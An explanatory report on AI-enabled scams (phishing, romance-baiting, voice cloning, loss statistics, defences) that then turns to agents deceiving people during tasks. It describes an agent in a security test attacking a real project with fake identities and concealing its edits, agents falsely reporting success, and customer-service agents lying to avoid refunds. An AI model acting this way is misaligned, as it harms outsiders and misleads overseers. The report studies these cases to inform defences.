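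The older volunteers clicked on 4.5% of the emails they were sent. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a much larger field study of ordinary simulated phishing at a company, employees clicked on 5.67% of 117,864 emails. The people and emails in the two studies differ too much to compare AI with human writing. But the field study does suggest that the 54% in the university trial reflects the effect of a well-aimed email to students more than phishing in general.

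### A week with two strangers

Romance-baiting takes longer than getting someone to click on a link because it depends on trust that builds over weeks. To test whether an LLM can build that trust, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat by text with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. One partner was a human and the other was a system that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers believed both were people. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' methods but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

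Of the 22 people who finished, 46% complied with the LLM's request and 18% with the human's, a difference of about six people. They also reported significantly more emotional trust in the LLM, though not significantly more confidence in its reliability, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant described it as "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". When the LLM forgot a participant's name, the participant accepted its apology for being forgetful.

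The comparison favours the LLM in several ways. The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their job after six hours of training, so they lacked a professional scammer's experience. The human recommended a puzzle app and the LLM a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have wanted the productivity app more. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending money. And because the volunteers had agreed to keep talking, the trial can't show whether an LLM would get past the first few messages, where many real targets stop replying.

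Even so, the study tested the stage that takes up most of the gangs' labour, and the LLM's advantage seems to have come from expressing empathy and attention, which users also value in an honest companion. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. They may have reinterpreted small oddities in hindsight, as the researchers suggest, or they may have noticed them all along but had no reason to suspect an AI.

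### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person's voice from recordings. In a "distress scam", a caller who sounds like a relative claims to be in trouble and to need money at once. The scammer doesn't have to build trust because the victim already trusts the relative, and the apparent emergency discourages the victim from checking. The scam can be over in one phone call. In a version aimed at companies, a caller with an executive's voice approves a transfer.

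Better voices should make these calls more convincing, but how much more is uncertain. Fraudsters used the same story before voice cloning existed, relying on a bad line and a frightened listener. Listening tests can therefore only partly measure the effect of better voices. People who sit in a quiet room and know that some of the voices are fake have a better chance of noticing one than a father who thinks he can hear his daughter crying, so good scores on the test would not show that he was safe.

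### What the official figures count

People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The report counts complaints related to AI for the first time. There were 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives a breakdown by type.

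| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments) | $3.0 billion | over $30 million | about 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | over $19 million | about 2% |

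Distress scams that used cloned voices of relatives accounted for about another $5 million. Phishing and spoofing were the most common kind of complaint, but accounted for only $216 million, about 1% of total losses. Phishing can lead to other crimes, but most reported losses come from frauds that involve longer conversations.

According to PPC Land, the FBI's AI figures cover complaints that refer to AI, so they depend on what victims noticed. A person who spent two months texting with a stranger usually doesn't know whether the stranger used ChatGPT to polish the messages. Only about 2% of romance-scam losses come from complaints that refer to AI, yet every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used it daily. The two groups of scams only partly overlap, since many victims of romance-baiting probably report an investment fraud. The figures may also overcount AI use, because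 a victim may mistake a skilled human impersonator for AI, or mention AI because the fake investment was supposedly an AI company.

iTnews takes the small AI share of investment fraud to mean that most victims can't recognise the technology's role. It could equally mean that most of those frauds didn't need AI. The complaints can't separate the two explanations, and Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that AI-assisted scams are well documented but that systematic data on how common and how serious they are remain limited.

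Estimates that correct for unreported fraud don't clarify AI's share of the losses. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency thinks the true cost for 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. (The FTC's database includes reports from other agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice.) The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's $893 million. The group's overall estimate is also about seven times the FBI's total, so its AI figure appears to contain no new information about AI.

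A sceptic can also point out that this kind of crime was run on an industrial scale before chatbots could help. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Southeast Asia, where gangs were already forcing people to hold large numbers of conversations. The FBI's figures are consistent with the sceptic's view. Reported losses rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, and have risen by 21% to 33% a year since. Growth might have slowed further without AI, and the figures also reflect changes in cryptocurrency use and willingness to report. But anyone who attributes the recent increase mainly to AI has to explain why losses grew faster before then.

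The interviews and loss figures suggest that AI has so far mostly made existing workers more productive. If the models become cheaper than captive labour, gangs could operate without the large compounds that police can raid. Gressel and colleagues expect experienced humans to keep handling the final request for longer, because it is brief and a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

### Defences that do not depend on spotting AI

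Asking a suspicious contact whether they are an AI is close to useless. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of the question 20 times each to three commercial models that had been told to keep up a human persona, and none admitted to being an AI. The best of three commercial content filters flagged 18.8% of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations covering the first two stages of the scam, but every flag was for something other than the scam, such as a teasing remark classed as harassment. The filters had little to detect because these conversations are friendly until someone asks for money.

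Software that judges what a sender wants is more promising when the text already contains the request. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones. Because the study included so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which few people would tolerate in their inbox.

**Call-backs** spare people from having to judge whether a message is genuine. WMAR's *You're on a hit list* quotes an FBI agent, Keith Custer, whose father had received emails about fraudulent charges on his credit card. The emails contained the card's last four digits and links to the company's real website. Only the phone number was false, and Custer needed a minute to work that out. Anyone who rang the number printed on the card would have been safe even without spotting the false one. A father who gets a call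 in his daughter's cloned voice can likewise hang up and ring her usual number, which works however good the clone is.

A call-back works only if there is a real person or company to call. An invented lover has no independent number, so the victim needs another way to check identity. A short video call is no longer a good check because the gangs routinely swap faces. Gressel and colleagues suggest setting tasks that LLMs find hard, but this would fail against a human scammer and could stop working with the next model. Meeting in person is a much stronger check, but a victim who has spent two months growing close to someone may not want to check, which favours defences that someone else can operate.

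Banks can **refuse or delay a payment**. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of the AI-written emails told Heiding and Lermen that his bank had recently saved him from a real scam by declining the transaction. A delay also gives a relative or the police time to intervene. Bank payments account for the largest reported losses in the FTC's data, so the measure would cover much of the money lost. It would help less with cryptocurrency, which is involved in more than half of the losses in the FBI's report, because a bank can delay the purchase of coins but not their later transfer. The measure would also delay some legitimate payments.

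In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and contacts them. An FBI release, reprinted in Alaska Native News' *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*, says the operation has warned more than 8,000 people since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $60,000 per person. The savings figure depends on the FBI's estimate of how much more these people would have paid. Some would have stopped anyway because they ran out of money or became suspicious, and without a comparison group nobody can say how many. Custer put the savings for 2025 at over $200 million, compared with $7.2 billion in reported losses to such scams that year.

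Cheaper conversation also makes all these defences less of a deterrent. In the illustrative scam with a $2,000 gain, if payment delays cut the success rate from one in 60 to one in 120, a scammer paying $20 a conversation would start losing money and stop, which would also protect people whose banks don't delay payments. At $0.20 a conversation, the scam would still be very profitable, so the delays would protect only the people they directly affect. To deter scammers, a defence would have to raise costs that AI doesn't lower, for example by making it harder to open the accounts used to move the money out.

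## Systems that deceive people to complete a task

Fraudsters use chatbots to deceive victims, but AI systems have also deceived people without being told to, because a false statement helped with their assigned task. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that use software tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for many hours with nobody watching.

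### How a task can lead to a lie

Suppose a company tells an agent to get a signed form from a supplier by Friday, and the supplier's clerk replies that she needs her director's approval first. The agent can report to the company that the form will be late, or it can tell the clerk that her director has already agreed. Its training text includes many examples of people persuading reluctant clerks, some honestly and some not, so it can write either message well. Only the false message might get the form by Friday, so an agent trying to meet the deadline has more reason to send that one.

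The agent's honesty training, its instructions or a filter on its messages may prevent the lie. If none of them is strong enough, the clerk gets a false message from a system that has nothing against her and no aim beyond the form. (This is intention only in the functional sense discussed earlier.)

An early example is Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in private messages. Meta trained it to be largely honest, but researchers who later read its games found that it had promised to protect England after agreeing with Germany to attack it. Diplomacy rewards betrayal and its players expect it, so nobody was wronged, but the goal of winning evidently led Cicero to make a false promise despite its training.

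### The software maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive someone who had not agreed to play a game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

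AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five. One of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs was affected.

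In the worst case, after the intended methods failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that an unrelated project there was part of the exercise (Infobae, *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real*, 2026). It submitted malicious code to the project, then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection with the test, into approving it.

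Much of this was skilled communication. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and another thanked it for the independent review. Herald Corp's *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that the agent had worked out that leaving a few minutes between posts would make them look like separate opinions. It also signed one bug report in Danish for a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to Thubron in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

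Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to. AISI had not thought a prohibition clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That would lead any persistent system to look for other solutions, but it can't fully explain the behavior, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

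### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". If it had good reason to believe this, the attack was closer to a misunderstanding than to deception.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a follow-up by AISI, tested this by replaying the incident on a simulated internet. The researchers restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious code. They gave it a summary of its progress instead of the full transcript, as is normally done for agents on long tasks. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real.

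When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered with about four of these statements that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The agent's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it frequently pointed out that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue its task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training encourages it by rewarding finished tasks, though they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect. Such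 reasoning can also make a harmful plan look harmless to anyone checking the agent's working notes.

Infobae reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when researchers had edited its notes beforehand to warn that real people could be hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack at rates of 0% to 13%.

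The two sets of replays seem to give conflicting results on whether information helps. The most likely reason is that AISI restarted the agent after it had already settled on the attack. Anthropic calls this "momentum". In its progress notes, the agent treats the plan as sound, much as a chatbot that has once endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it.

### Lying under pressure in ordinary work

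Many more agents report on their own work than take part in hacking exercises. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each in two versions with the same facts and tools. The neutral version contained only routine requirements, while the other added a reason to deceive, such as an editor's warning that missing a deadline could lead to replacement, or a system that accepted whatever the agent reported. In a typical deception, the agent claimed that a download had succeeded after a tool returned a message that the file did not exist.

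| Kind of task | Nine models, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% → 51% | 2% → 37% | 9% → 36% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 20% → 64% |
| Long tasks with changing information | 31% → 87% | 2% → 48% | 58% → 83% |

Each cell gives the share of deceptive runs in the neutral version, then in the version with a reason to deceive.

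The increases are better evidence of deception than the levels. A model that loses track of a long task may report something false by mistake, which probably accounts for part of the 31%. But confusion should affect both versions about equally, so it can't easily explain a rise of 56 points. Another model judged what was deceptive, and it agreed with human raters in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, found similar behaviour in 11 models on 200 tasks with broken tools or mismatched sources. Agents typically guessed results or fabricated files without saying so, and instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little. These lies to the person who set the task can do serious damage if the task was, say, to check a patient's allergies, but they take less social skill than winning over a stranger.

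*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* comes closer to the stranger. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 18 models acted as customer-service agents in eight kinds of business, including airline refunds and health insurance. The procedure for each case was:

1. The model reads the policy and the customer's record and says what the customer is owed.
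2. If the answer is right, the model receives a private business goal, such as keeping refunds low. The goal does not mention lying.
3. The model talks to a simulated customer, who can look up the policy.
4. A judge records any false claim, whether the customer caught it, and whether the customer got the refund.

The first step makes it unlikely that a model later denies the entitlement out of ignorance, because the model has just stated it correctly. Some models rarely made false claims when given only the business goal, while others did so in several kinds of business. In one example, the agent invents a rule about opened packages to avoid a refund. Most models lied substantially more when the researchers told them to, so a model that doesn't lie unprompted may still lie when an operator tells it to.

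### Early strategy or an artefact of the tests

AISI regards the July incident as the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Several details support calling the deception strategic: the agent tailored its false statements to the listener, made them support each other, and concealed what it had done when challenged. A system that was merely mistaken would also have had no need for the second account.

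A sceptic can reply that the conditions were contrived. The exercise required the model to behave like a hacker, with the filters off and sometimes with a task that looked impossible. A model that has learned from stories about hackers will produce a hacker's lies, and in a simulated network it is plausible that the people are simulated too. "Lie" also implies that the speaker knows the truth and wants to hide it, which may not be the case when a model gives a false progress report.

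In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier describes "genie-like behavior", in which a wish comes true in a way the wisher didn't expect. The article gives the example of an agent in Australia whose user wanted a place in an early gym class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and removed someone else's reservation.

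The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Anthropic called the fake identities a severe form of dishonesty, but it also concluded that Mythos 5 had no goals of its own and was trying to solve the task throughout. The sceptic's account of role-play explains fairly well why the attack began, but less well why the agent continued after 16 corrections, when it could say that the victim was real. A maintainer who merges malicious code is also harmed just as much if the agent was role-playing.

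Some of the disagreement can be tested. For instance, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says about a statement under pressure with its answers when questioned about it three times without pressure.

| Test | If the deception is strategic | If it is error or role-play | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the truth when nothing depends on it | It answers correctly, then says something false under pressure | A mistaken model is wrong both times | Some models deny customers what they had just said was owed |
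| Remove the reason to deceive | False statements largely stop | Errors continue | Rates fall sharply in *DecepEval*, but not to zero |
| Make clear that the target is real | Deception continues if it still helps | Role-play stops | Mythos 5 mostly continued once it had settled on the attack |
| Observe agents that have no sign of a test | Deception continues | Role-play prompted by the test disappears | Very little evidence |

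Simulated tests can't fill the last row. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six ranged from 0% to 8%. But GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs, so its rate may overstate how often it would do this in real use. Newer Anthropic models had very low rates but suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so they might attempt more attacks when they don't suspect a test. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles, which a more capable model might have overcome.

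Better evidence would come from the records of agents doing routine jobs. Investigators could compare what an agent's tools returned with what it told suppliers, customers or officials, and count how many false statements helped the task and how many hindered it. Honest errors should include both kinds, so a large excess of helpful ones would suggest deception. AISI has so far seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but AI companies and their business customers hold most of the records that would show it.

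### How skill affects success and detection

A clumsy lie usually fails, and the person who saw through it may report it. If the maintainer had believed the two fake reviewers, there might have been no complaint and nothing obviously wrong in the text. Known incidents are therefore a poor measure of harm when systems are becoming better communicators. Suppose agents make 100 attempts to deceive people, of which 5 succeed and people notice 80. If greater skill raises the successes to 40 and lowers the number noticed to 30, there are fewer known incidents but eight times as much harm.

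The customer-service study measured the success of lies separately from their frequency. In one training experiment, fine-tuning a model on dialogues graded for deception did not make it lie more often when it had the business goal. In control conversations without that goal, however, the lies it still told were more successful, a change that counting lies alone would have missed.

In July, AISI's security team first noticed unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Both defences worked without anyone having to judge how convincing the messages were. Like ringing a bank on the number printed on the card, such checks are as effective against a fluent message as a clumsy one. Even so, AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

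Stating clear limits can also make the attempt less likely. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios in which the model most often overstepped its limits and added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unsanctioned actions against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The early warning and the "DO NOT ATTACK" section had a similar effect on Mythos 5. Such limits are easy to add and prevent most attempts, but the remaining rate of around one in ten is far too high for an agent that contacts thousands of people.

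Requiring a system to ask for permission helps only if a person answers. In the same ten scenarios, before the extra line was added, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that message as approval in 44% of runs.

AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor exercises as they run and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. The check on tasks deals most directly with the pressure to deceive. An ordinary business could similarly let an agent report failure without penalty and avoid prompts that threaten to replace it. In *DecepEval*, the versions without such pressure had 64% to 81% fewer deceptive runs on average, depending on the kind of task.
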